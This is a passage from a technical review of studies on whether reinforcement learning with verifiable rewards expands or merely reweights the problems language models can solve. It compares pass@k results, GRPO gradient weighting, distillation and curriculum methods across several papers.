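For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained on the GSM8K and MATH training problems using GRPO. This algorithm generates a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The comparison also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which are known for strong results on the AIME. For code, it included a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming problems and the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder, and for images, a vision model trained on geometry problems.

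Yue and colleagues sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long for most models, and about 32,000 for DeepCoder and its base model. They drew 128 responses per problem on most of the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME. They gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, although including them is common practice, and the base models often produced badly formatted answers as a result. Leaving out the examples probably lowered the base models' scores, so it can't explain their lead at large k.

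The base models caught up with their trained versions on every mathematics benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of samples, and then solved more problems. On Minerva, a set of 272 problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128, or roughly 24 problems. On AIME 2024, a trained model led by nearly 30 points at k = 1, but its base model eventually caught up. The results for code and images were similar, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the code results.

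Trained models usually give less varied responses than their base models, so comparing the two at the same temperature might have been unfair to the trained models. Yue and colleagues therefore raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

### The argument that training only reweights responses

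Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability. They argue that it makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's coverage limits what the trained model can do.

They support this by comparing which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved. On Minerva, training increased the number of problems with success rates near 100% and reduced the number with rates of 10% or 20%, but it also increased the number with no successes.

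They also examined whether the base model could have written the trained model's responses. For this they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. If the text has T tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of q₁, the second a probability of q₂ after seeing the first, and so on, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(q_1\,q_2\cdots q_T\right)^{-1/T}.$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from both models. The base model assigned the trained model's responses perplexities similar to the lowest it assigned its own. The researchers take this to mean that the base model is quite likely to produce such responses.

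Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is poorly suited to the question because it averages over all tokens. If a base model gives every token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, but the solution becomes about 3 × 10¹⁹ times less likely. A solution can therefore have an ordinary perplexity even if it depends on a few steps that the base model would almost never take.

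### Six training algorithms

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RLVR algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested the trained models on 821 others. They measured the gap between each trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. A gap of zero would mean that one response from the trained model was as good as 256 from the base model with a perfect verifier.

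| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |

The gap was more than 40 points for every algorithm. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from making full use of what the base model can do. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because some of the base model's successes in 256 attempts could be lucky answers, which training can't turn into a reliable method.

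The table gives little support to the claim that training reduces coverage. Three of the six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, and the largest fall was 2.1 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, all six had a higher pass@256 than the base model. But as GRPO training went from 150 to 450 steps, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, while pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 28.3%.

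In a more recent experiment, the trained model also lost its lead at large k without clearly falling behind. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 512 responses to each of 120 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO. Pass@1 was 10.3% for the base model and 19.8% for the trained one, but pass@256 was 61.6% and 61.4%. With the 8-billion-parameter models, the base model led by 1.5 points at k = 256.

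### Distillation as a contrast

Distillation trains a model to imitate responses written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had clearly higher coverage than the base model at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation, unlike RLVR, can add new reasoning patterns.

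That comparison changes several things at once. The distilled model learned from many of R1's responses, while the RLVR model learned from its own attempts at a different set of problems. R1 had also gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn from a stronger one, but not that reinforcement learning never produces anything new.

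*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made a more closely matched comparison, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and using the same dataset for supervised fine-tuning and for DAPO, an RLVR algorithm. With 256 samples per problem, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO had the higher pass@1 (40.8% versus 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning had the higher pass@256 (66.9% versus 55.1%).

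A small amount of help from a teacher may be enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that repeats three steps:

1. Draw 256 responses to each training problem to find out how hard it is for the current model.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to ten problems it rarely solves and ten it hasn't solved in 256 attempts.
3. Train it further with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

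Three rounds of this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the limit Yue and colleagues reported applies to a particular kind of training and not to reinforcement learning in general. It doesn't refute their finding, because the teacher's solutions come from outside the model.

Training a model to imitate another model's solutions can also make it worse at other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B and tested them on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Gemma-3-12B-IT got worse on all 14, and Qwen3-14B-Base, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, got worse on ten.

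### Training for longer

The reinforcement learning runs that Yue and colleagues examined were mostly short, and longer training might let a model discover more. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers published ProRL, a method that keeps a model exploring over a much longer run. They reported that prolonged training could substantially expand a model's reasoning in areas where its base model was not already well trained.

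Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, later compared two ProRL models with the model they were trained from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was itself already distilled. They used up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles. In comparing each ProRL model with the starting model, they recorded whether both, only one, or neither had solved each question at least once.

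Training expanded coverage on some tasks but not others. On three Reasoning Gym tasks, including a planning task called BoxNet and one type of graph colouring, the ProRL model solved more problems than its starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another, harder graph-colouring task, its pass@1 was 96%, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, its pass@1 was 28%, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved more problems, 40% compared with 30%.

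Over all 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but it failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Sampling the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses, because rare successes don't appear in every set of samples, but a difference as large as 175 to 48 is very unlikely to be chance. Wu and colleagues also tested six other trained models, and losses exceeded gains for every one, though sometimes by a small margin. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, had 23 losses and 16 gains.

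Wu and colleagues also measured the perplexity of solutions written by other models. On olympiad problems that only the ProRL model had solved, training lowered the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions from 1.65 to 1.38. On AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model had solved, training raised it from 1.70 to 2.12. Training thus made these solutions more probable where coverage grew and less probable where it shrank, which is consistent with the sampling results.

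### A trillion-parameter model

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without any human-written reasoning. During early training, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. After 3,600 steps, pass@1 reached 89% on AIME 2024.

Tang and colleagues interpret the early rise as discovery, in which the model finds new ways to reason, and the later period as sharpening, in which it learns to use them consistently. If this is right, researchers could find either expansion or reweighting depending on when they measure coverage. Wu and colleagues found something similar in a smaller model, whose coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through training but ended below its initial level.

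The early rise could also have happened without the model learning new mathematics, because a model that learns to reason at length and finish its answers properly will solve more problems in 1,024 attempts. Tang and colleagues say that their pretrained model rarely reasoned step by step. During training, they rewarded it for putting its answers in a required format and let its responses grow from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. They describe the early gains as unlocking "dormant" abilities, and elsewhere they call the knowledge gained in pretraining a rigid upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve.

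### Mathematics training and other tasks

Cheng and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of coverage across tasks. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already instruction-tuned, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then drew 1,024 responses to each test problem.

| Model and benchmark | Number of problems | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
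| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 30 | 23 | 25 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 100 | 34 | 51 |
| Qwen, CodeContests | 377 | 238 | 240 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 100 | 16 | 30 |

The AIME results are very weak evidence about whether training reduces the number of problems a model can solve. After training, Qwen no longer solved two AIME 2024 problems. Before training, it had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. If those rates were its exact success probabilities and training hadn't changed them, it would still have had a 5% chance of no successes on the first problem in the second test, and a 37% chance on the other. On AIME 2025, it gained one problem with a single success and another with 24 successes. The gain with 24 successes is almost certainly real, but the other three changes could be chance.

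The gains are much larger on BoxNet, a task neither model had trained on, which involves planning how to move boxes to their targets. Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Gemma's fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the trained model still solved at least once all 16 problems that the base model had solved, and it solved 14 more. Gemma thus reverses the usual crossover, with the base model ahead at k = 1 and the trained model ahead at k = 1,024.

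On CodeContests, whether the number of problems solved rose or fell depended on the training data. When Qwen's training set included an additional 5,000 programming problems, pass@1 rose from 19.7% before training to 31.6% after, but the number of problems solved fell from 238 to 228. The trained model failed on 22 problems that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the decline may be due to chance.

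Training can remove a model's solutions to some CodeContests problems and make others solvable, while total coverage hardly changes. One problem requires adding up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, including with a program that first sorted the numbers. After training on mathematics and code, all 1,024 of the model's programs ran out of time. The trained model solved another problem, about switching on lamps, 74 times, while the base model never solved it.

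### Did the base model already know the answers?

One direct test of the reweighting account is to give the base model more attempts at problems that only the trained model solved. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. When they drew 64 responses to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

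This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose problems that the base model had failed only once, in a response generated by taking the most probable token at every step. When they sampled at random instead, the base model succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts and solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts, so most were well within its ability. A stronger test would use problems that the base model had failed hundreds or thousands of times, like the 48 questions that only the second ProRL model solved.

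In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues found that short training mainly taught the model to present its answers in the format the grader required. They identified patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened and added them to the base model as it generated text. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after the short training. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. But 2,000 further training steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the answers themselves.

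Zhang and colleagues found another simple change that recovers part of the benefit. Their trained Qwen3-4B model typically began its responses with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its pass@1 on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. The word can't have taught the model any mathematics, so at least this part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had.

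Other evidence suggests that training makes models use approaches they rarely or never used before. Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the solution methods in 16 responses per question from Qwen before and after mathematics training. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a method that didn't appear in the base model's responses to the same question. However, 16 responses are too few to show that the base model never uses a method. A method it used 10% of the time would have a 19% chance of not appearing in any of them.

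### What success or failure at large k can show

Without a cutoff such as top-p, a base model gives every response some probability, so all training, including distillation, only changes probabilities that were already above zero. Taken literally, the claim that RLVR only reweights the base model's responses is therefore true of any training method. To test the claim, researchers have to specify how improbable a response must be before it counts as beyond the base model. With pass@k, the choice of k sets that threshold.

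Suppose training raises the success probability from 20% to 60% on half the problems in a benchmark and lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Training seems to have made more than a third of the benchmark unsolvable at k = 256, but none of it at k = 10,000. The trained model can still solve the harder problems, but it will solve far fewer of them if it is limited to 256 attempts at each.

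A success at large k is also weak evidence of practical ability. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, its user needs a reliable verifier and has to check about a thousand responses. Some of these successes are lucky guesses. When researchers require a minimum success rate, as with Cover@τ, or valid reasoning, as with CoT-Pass@K, the base model's advantage shrinks or disappears in some experiments.

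A failure at large k also doesn't show that an ability is absent. If all 1,024 attempts fail, the success probability could still be as high as about 0.3%. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 after it, so its success probability had probably risen at least 250-fold. Perhaps the base model would have found the solution in 10,000 attempts, in which case training reweighted a response that the model could already produce. But for practical purposes, the trained model can solve a problem that the base model couldn't.

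The coverage of a trained model may also understate what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid of their base and trained Qwen3-4B models. When the two models had different most probable next tokens, the hybrid used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. The hybrid's pass@1 was 19.0%, close to the trained model's 19.8%, but its pass@256 was 67.5%, about six points above both models. This lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly misses significance over the base model.

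Mixing whole responses from the two models gave no such improvement, so the benefit came from combining them within a response. The hybrid runs both models at every token, so each attempt takes more compute. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result doesn't prove that training created new reasoning paths. But it suggests that the trained model's choices can help solve problems that neither model solves alone in 256 attempts.

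The crossover is therefore good evidence that RLVR often improves single responses much more than it expands coverage at a few hundred samples, and sometimes reduces that coverage. It is weak evidence for a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can teach. The BoxNet results count against such a limit in practice, because a model went from almost never solving a problem to usually solving it.

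### Small open models and frontier systems

Most of this evidence comes from open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, often after only a few hundred training steps. Ring-Zero, with a trillion parameters, is an exception, but Tang and colleagues tracked its pass@1,024 only early in training. None of these studies compares a leading closed model, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with its own base model. Outside researchers usually can't make that comparison because they can't sample from the base model.

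The results may not carry over to frontier-scale models. A stronger base model already solves more problems, which leaves fewer for training to add on the same benchmark. It also occasionally solves harder training problems, so RLVR has more correct responses to reinforce. Testing which effect matters more would require a frontier-scale base model, its trained version, and problems hard enough that the base model rarely solves them in thousands of attempts.

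## How training narrows or widens coverage

RLVR can reinforce only the good responses that a model samples during training. If a model solves a prompt once in a hundred attempts and training draws eight responses at a time, usually none of the eight will be correct.

### One update of GRPO

GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments on the crossover, starts by sampling a group of G responses to a prompt. A verifier gives each response a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward r̄ from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation s:

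$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

This number is the response's advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In a group of eight responses with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38, so the update raises the success's probability a lot and lowers each failure's slightly.

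If all eight responses fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If each response succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10%, 92% when p is 1%, and 98% when p is 0.2%. At 1%, it takes about 13 groups on average to get one that contains a success.

Hard prompts also have less influence on average. Decugis and colleagues write the gradient of a prompt's success probability as

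$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\nabla_S-\nabla_F),$$

where ∇_S is the average change in the model's parameters that would make a successful response more probable, and ∇_F is the same for a failed one. Without the division by s, GRPO follows this gradient on average. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0099 when p is 1%. Dividing by s roughly replaces the factor with its square root, which reduces the difference from 25-fold to 5-fold. In both versions, the prompts with the most influence are those the model solves about half the time.

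### How rare correct answers disappear

Training can change a model's responses to a prompt that gives no signal, because all prompts share the same model parameters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this is how training reduces coverage. While every group of responses sampled for a hard prompt fails, updates from easier prompts make the model's responses less varied in general. The rare correct answer to the hard prompt may then become too improbable to sample before training has reinforced it. Zhou attributes this loss to limited sampling, because training on the exact average reward for a prompt, instead of a small sample, would raise the probability of a correct answer however rare it was. *POPE* (2026) describes a similar competition between solved and unsolved problems and calls it ray interference.

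Zhou sorts prompts into four classes by the base model's success probability.

| Class | Base success probability |
|---|---|
| Solved-easy | above 60% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% |
| Boundary | about 0.2% to 10% |
| Out of reach | below about 0.2% |

The lowest limit corresponds to a pass@256 of 40%. Zhou predicts that the losses will occur mostly on boundary prompts. Making the model's most common answers more common does no harm on easy prompts, and there is little coverage to lose on prompts that are too hard for the model.

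The proposed remedy, per-problem base anchoring, draws eight responses to each training prompt from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, the prompt gets ordinary GRPO updates. If none is, training penalises the model for moving away from the base model's distribution on that prompt. The penalty applies to about 70% of the prompts. These often include prompts that are out of reach as well as boundary prompts, because eight samples are too few to distinguish them.

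Zhou tested anchoring on Qwen2.5-7B with competition problems from Omni-MATH, training three times with different random seeds. The base model had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1%. GRPO alone raised average pass@1 to 25.1% but lowered average pass@256 to 68.3%, while GRPO with anchoring raised them to 29.0% and 73.0%. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary problems by 39 points, but with anchoring it was about 2 points above the base model's.

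These results need independent replication. Zhou reports that GRPO lost about 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but an appendix gives only about 201 losses across all four classes and doesn't explain the difference. Zhou also describes the GRPO averages on Omni-MATH as coming from three new runs, but they are identical to the decimal to those Yue and colleagues published for the same model.

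In one control run, leaving out the prompts that anchoring would have protected reduced the loss on boundary problems from 39 points to 12. If those prompts had contributed almost nothing to training, leaving them out should have changed little. Some of the damage may therefore come from the occasional updates on those prompts, as when a group has one success and the update also makes its seven failures less likely.

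### Training on easy problems or hard ones

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training on easy problems narrows coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, removed the problems that the trained model still couldn't solve, and divided the rest by difficulty. They then trained new models on only the easy or only the hard problems. The table shows pass@128 after 512 training steps.

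| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems alone avoided most of the loss, which fits Zhou's account. The gains over the base model are small, about one problem on MATH-500.

When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model got worse at problems it had been able to solve. But on problems that the base model had never solved, coverage rose steadily, and it rose much more than it did for a model trained on all the problems. The base model would have solved some of these problems on a second try, but that would have helped both trained models, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. A single coverage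 figure for a benchmark can therefore hide gains on its hardest problems when the model gets worse at easier ones.

They attribute the pattern to primacy bias, the tendency of a network's early learning to restrict what it learns later. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, reinforcement learning reduced the coverage of networks that had first trained mostly on a few common digits, but not of networks that started from random parameters. They also found that a linear approximation around the base model closely reproduced language models trained with RLVR, but not models fine-tuned on written solutions. They conclude that RLVR mostly reuses the base model's internal features, which suits problems the model already handles well. But the fine-tuned models had probably changed more overall, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

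### Reweighting strategies

Both accounts so far concern which prompts get reinforced. Cheng and colleagues look at which ways of solving a problem remain after training. They used 240 questions, with 16 responses to each, to compare Qwen3-14B-Base before and after mathematics training. They counted analytic reduction and exhaustive search, for example, as different strategies but ignored differences in notation.

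The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training (95% confidence interval for the decrease: 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search in all 16 responses. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's samples. On another programming question, for example, the base model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 responses, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16.

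Cheng and colleagues explain these changes with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Training on a prompt favours every strategy that works on it. The effect carries over to a new prompt x in proportion to how similar the two prompts are in the model's internal features. Let S(x) be the strategies that get the most total support in this way, M(x) the strategies that actually work on x, and π₀ the base model's probability of choosing each one. If the model carries out every strategy perfectly, its success probability after long training is

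$$p_{\text{trained}}(x)=\frac{\pi_0(S(x)\cap M(x)\mid x)}{\pi_0(S(x)\mid x)}.$$

In other words, training removes the strategies outside S(x) and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

Suppose the base model attempts a problem by algebra 60% of the time, by cases 38% and by symmetry 2%, and only symmetry works. Its pass@256 is 99.4%. If training eliminates symmetry, the success probability and pass@256 both fall to zero. If training instead eliminates algebra and keeps the other two approaches in the same proportion, the success probability rises to 5%.

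Coverage can also rise without any new strategy. Suppose the only strategy that works has a probability of 0.02%, which gives a pass@256 of 5%. If training removes every other strategy except one that fails and had a probability of 1%, and the two that remain keep their relative probabilities, the success probability rises to about 2% and pass@256 to 99%.

Cheng and colleagues prove conditions for each outcome across a whole benchmark. For 256 attempts, one version of their theorem is:

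- Coverage falls by more than 10 points if training removes every working strategy on at least 20% of the prompts, and the base model's success probability was at or below 1.2% on no more than 5% of them.
- Coverage rises by more than 5 points if the base model's success probability was at or below 0.1% on at least 20% of the prompts, and the trained model's is at or below 1.2% on no more than 5%.

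The theory makes strong assumptions, including that training prompts share no internal features and that training removes unfavoured strategies completely. It also can't predict the result for a real model, because nobody can list the strategies or measure their support. It is useful because it shows that the same process can produce both the gains on BoxNet and the losses on AIME 2024.

### Training for pass@k directly

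Ordinary RLVR maximises pass@1. A developer who plans to draw k responses to each prompt can maximise pass@k instead. By the chain rule, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

The pass@k gradient for a prompt has the same direction as the pass@1 gradient but a different weight, which depends on p, the probability that a single sample succeeds. For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 when p is 1% and 0.06 when p is 50%. *RSPO* (2025) points out that training for pass@k strengthens the update only where this weight is above 1, which for k = 8 means p is below about 26%.

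∇p contains the factor p(1 − p), so the total factor for pass@k is kp(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1).

| Success probability | Factor for pass@1 | Factor for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.344 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.090 | practically 0 |

Walder and Karkhanis estimate this gradient without bias by changing the rewards in a group of n responses. Each good response gets k/n, and each bad one gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the other responses, picked at random, include a good one. With n = 8 and k = 4, a single good response gets 0.5 and the seven bad ones get 0.21 each. If four responses are good, the bad ones get 0.49 each, so the update hardly distinguishes them from the good ones. With five or more good responses, all the rewards are equal. A group with no good responses still gives no signal, because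 every reward is zero.

Their results on MATH show what this kind of training gains and what it costs.

| Model | Trained for | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

They also report that changing k during training can improve both measures, and that training for pass@k can make progress on hard sets of tasks where ordinary training stalls.

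The gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point the same way on every prompt, but Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that they can conflict when averaged over prompts. In the pass@8 gradient, a prompt with a 5% success probability has about 3,200 times the weight of one with 70%. If improving the hard prompt makes the easier ones slightly worse, training can raise pass@8 while lowering pass@1.

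Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two measures were slightly aligned at first and increasingly opposed as training went on. In a separate test on two larger models, updates that would help hard MATH problems tended to hurt average pass@1. That test left out problems of medium difficulty, so it may overstate the conflict on a full training set.

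*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) finds that methods which adjust GRPO's advantages to favour pass@k sharply reduce the influence of prompts the model already solves fairly often. Decugis and colleagues looked for a prompt weighting between that of these methods and that of ordinary GRPO. They measured how training changed each prompt's log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). If every prompt gains the same amount, then as k grows, the unsolved share falls at the same rate as before training. On SWE-bench Verified, GRPO without the division by s had lowered the power-law exponent, but a factor of p(1 − p)², which is largest when p is one third, kept it at the base model's 0.39.

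On LiveCodeBench, the best pass@100 came from methods whose factor was largest for prompts with success probabilities between 25% and 40%. Maximising pass@100 directly would put the largest factor at roughly 1%, but very hard prompts produce so few successes that giving them most of the weight makes the updates noisy. FADE, the method Decugis and colleagues propose, keeps the largest factor at the model's average success rate as that rate changes during training. It outperformed the fixed weightings on LiveCodeBench at every k.

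### Help on problems the model can't solve

Reweighting can't help with a prompt if the model never samples a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* addresses this with a teacher's worked solutions to problems near the limit of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, because a little help is most likely to make those problems solvable. If the model still can't solve most of the training problems, the reinforcement learning that follows includes easier ones so that enough groups of samples contain a success.

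The five starting models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After three rounds of the method, the models solved 226 of these, but they failed on 38 problems that they had solved before. Some of the gains may have little to do with mathematics. One starting model, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, solved only 15% of MATH500 problems in a single attempt, far below its usual level, possibly because of a response-length limit or the answer format.

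The effect of distillation on coverage also depends on what the teacher provides. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the student never trains on a solution written by the teacher. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two different teachers. Training with one teacher raised average accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when they drew up to 1,024 responses from the original student and checked the reasoning by hand, they found no problem that only a trained student could solve.

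The trained students got only 256 attempts at each problem, which made gains in coverage harder to detect than losses. Both teachers were also further-trained versions of the model used as the student, so they may have had little new to teach it. The result doesn't rule out that a much stronger teacher could expand coverage this way.

A developer can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on more varied examples. When GRPO samples G responses to a prompt, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of correct solutions from the same pool. The solutions for one copy had varied sequences of reasoning steps, and those for the other had similar sequences. Both copies then went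 through the same reinforcement learning on computer-generated puzzles. The copy trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 test questions that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved.

In a related mathematics experiment, before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions produced both successes and failures on 54.7% of prompts, compared with 46.9% for the other model, although its average accuracy was slightly lower. This fits the paper's explanation that variety gives GRPO more to learn from, but the difference is only five prompts out of 64.

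### Whether base coverage predicts the result

Dong and colleagues found that a starting model's coverage alone is a poor guide to how good it will be after reinforcement learning, even though higher coverage should provide more successes to reinforce. They compared Qwen3-8B with a version prepared by on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B, then gave both the same reinforcement learning.

| | Original model | After distillation |
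|---|---|---|
| Pass@64 on training prompts | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Groups of eight with mixed results | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| Benchmark average before RL | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| Benchmark average after RL | 51.9 | 59.2 |

The two models started with nearly the same coverage, accuracy and share of useful groups, but finished more than seven points apart, with the distilled version ahead on all eight benchmarks. A third version, fine-tuned on the teacher's written solutions, had the highest average before reinforcement learning (37.8) and the lowest after it (47.5).

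Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moved the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, including those for less likely tokens, while leaving enough uncertainty for further learning. The version fine-tuned on written solutions, by contrast, had become much more certain of its next tokens. Their explanation is tentative, because they didn't vary closeness to the teacher and uncertainty separately. Models with equal pass@64 could also differ in which prompts they solved or in how sound their reasoning was.

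Coverage on the training prompts is still useful for checking whether reinforcement learning can start. If all the samples fail in nearly every group, GRPO gets almost no learning signal. Once a reasonable share of groups contain both successes and failures, how far the model improves depends on other things, such as which strategies training favours and whether progress on one prompt helps with others.

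### Repeated rounds of selection and training

Several rounds of selection and training can produce solutions that the original model would almost never find, if what the model learns on one prompt helps it with harder ones. Suppose the training prompts have five levels of difficulty, with success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. In each round, a developer draws 64 responses per prompt and trains the model on the good ones, and we assume this makes success ten times as likely at every level still below 10%.

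After four rounds, the success probability at the hardest level has risen from 0.001% to 10%. In the fifth round, 64 samples include a good response 99.9% of the time. The five rounds use 320 samples per prompt in total, while the original model would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of success at the hardest level. If training on some prompts didn't improve the model on others, those 320 samples would have about a 0.3% chance of including a good response at that level.

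The tenfold gain is hypothetical, but there is good evidence that learning carries over to problems outside the training set. In the software experiments by Decugis and colleagues, average success rose from 44% to 74% on training tasks and from 44% to 77% on SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model never trained on. The 226 newly solved cases in the curriculum experiment also came from test benchmarks, not the training set. Neither result shows that the gains would reach problems with success probabilities of one in 100,000.

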